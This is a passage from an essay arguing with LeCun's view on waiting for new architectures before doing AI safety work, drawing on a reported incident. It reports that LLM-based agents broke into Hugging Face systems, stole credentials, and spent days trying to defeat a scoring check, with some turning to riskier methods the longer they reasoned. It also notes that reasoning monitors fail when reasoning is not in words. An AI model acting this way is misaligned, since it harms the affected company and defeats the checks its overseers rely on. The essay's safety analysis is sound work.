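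LeCun may still be right that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence. Nothing in the Hugging Face attack suggests that the agents understood the physical world as well as a cat does. They got in each other's way, spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't run, and came nowhere near controlling humanity.

The attack shows that agents built on LLMs can still do serious harm, even if they are good at little besides breaking into computers. The first premise of the case for waiting is that the dangerous system will use an architecture nobody has yet. That premise is false for a system that can break into a company's computers and steal its credentials, though it may be true for a machine that could take over the world.

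In Seoul, LeCun added that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. This seems to conflict with his earlier statements that such systems are "intrinsically unsafe" and that safety should come from design rather than fine-tuning. He may mean that fine-tuning is good enough for chatbots. However, the harm to Hugging Face came from agents' actions rather than answers, and many of those agents acted despite any restraint they had learned in training.

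Only some of the safety work on these agents is likely to help with LeCun's future machines. Monitors that read a model's reasoning need that reasoning to be in words, and a planner that works with abstract descriptions of the world, as LeCun proposes, might give them nothing to read. His argument for waiting for the design is reasonable for that kind of work. But secure sandboxes, clear rules about who can stop a test, and training that rewards a machine for reporting that a task is impossible should be useful with almost any architecture.

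OpenAI reports that the incident was driven mainly by agents that did an enormous amount of reasoning, and that some turned to riskier methods as they reasoned for longer. This finding applies directly to LeCun's own proposed design. Byrnes had predicted that LeCun's planner would similarly become more likely to find a gap in its guardrails as it searched through more plans.
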